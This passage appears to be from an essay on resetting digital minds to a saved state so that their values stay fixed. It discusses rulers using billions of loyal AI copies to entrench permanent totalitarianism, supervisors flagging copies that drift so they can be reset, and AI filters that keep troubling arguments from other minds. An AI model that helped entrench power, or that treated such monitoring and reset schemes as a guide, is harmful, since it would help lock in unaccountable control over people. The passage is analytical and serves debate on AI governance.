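Resetting could also preserve the wrong values forever. Shulman notes that a ruler could copy one loyal saved state billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, with perhaps one copy to watch each resident. Such a force could protect a liberal constitution or ban weapons of mass destruction, but it could also maintain what he calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

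Human dictatorships have been vulnerable partly because dictators die and their officers sometimes change their minds. Resetting would remove both weaknesses. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky imagines a ruler programming a virtual world to return to an earlier state whenever someone else is about to take power. People outside could still destroy or alter the computer, but it might be light-years away. He adds that the same method could permanently protect human rights.

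A well-meaning project could make a smaller version of this mistake. Suppose its source doesn't consider the suffering of farm animals. If an experienced copy came to care about it, a fresh supervisor might report that the copy had drifted, and the operators would reset it. Forethought acknowledges that its methods suppress changes that come from reflection as well as those nearly everyone would want to prevent. An institution could even use simple AI systems to recognise troubling arguments and keep its other minds from seeing them.

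Operators could let people outside the project review and replace the saved state on fixed dates, so that mistakes in it could be corrected. These reviewers could consult copies that had reflected for centuries but had no power to act. The reviews would have to be frequent, because at 1,000 times human speed, an annual review would leave each mistake in place for a thousand subjective years.
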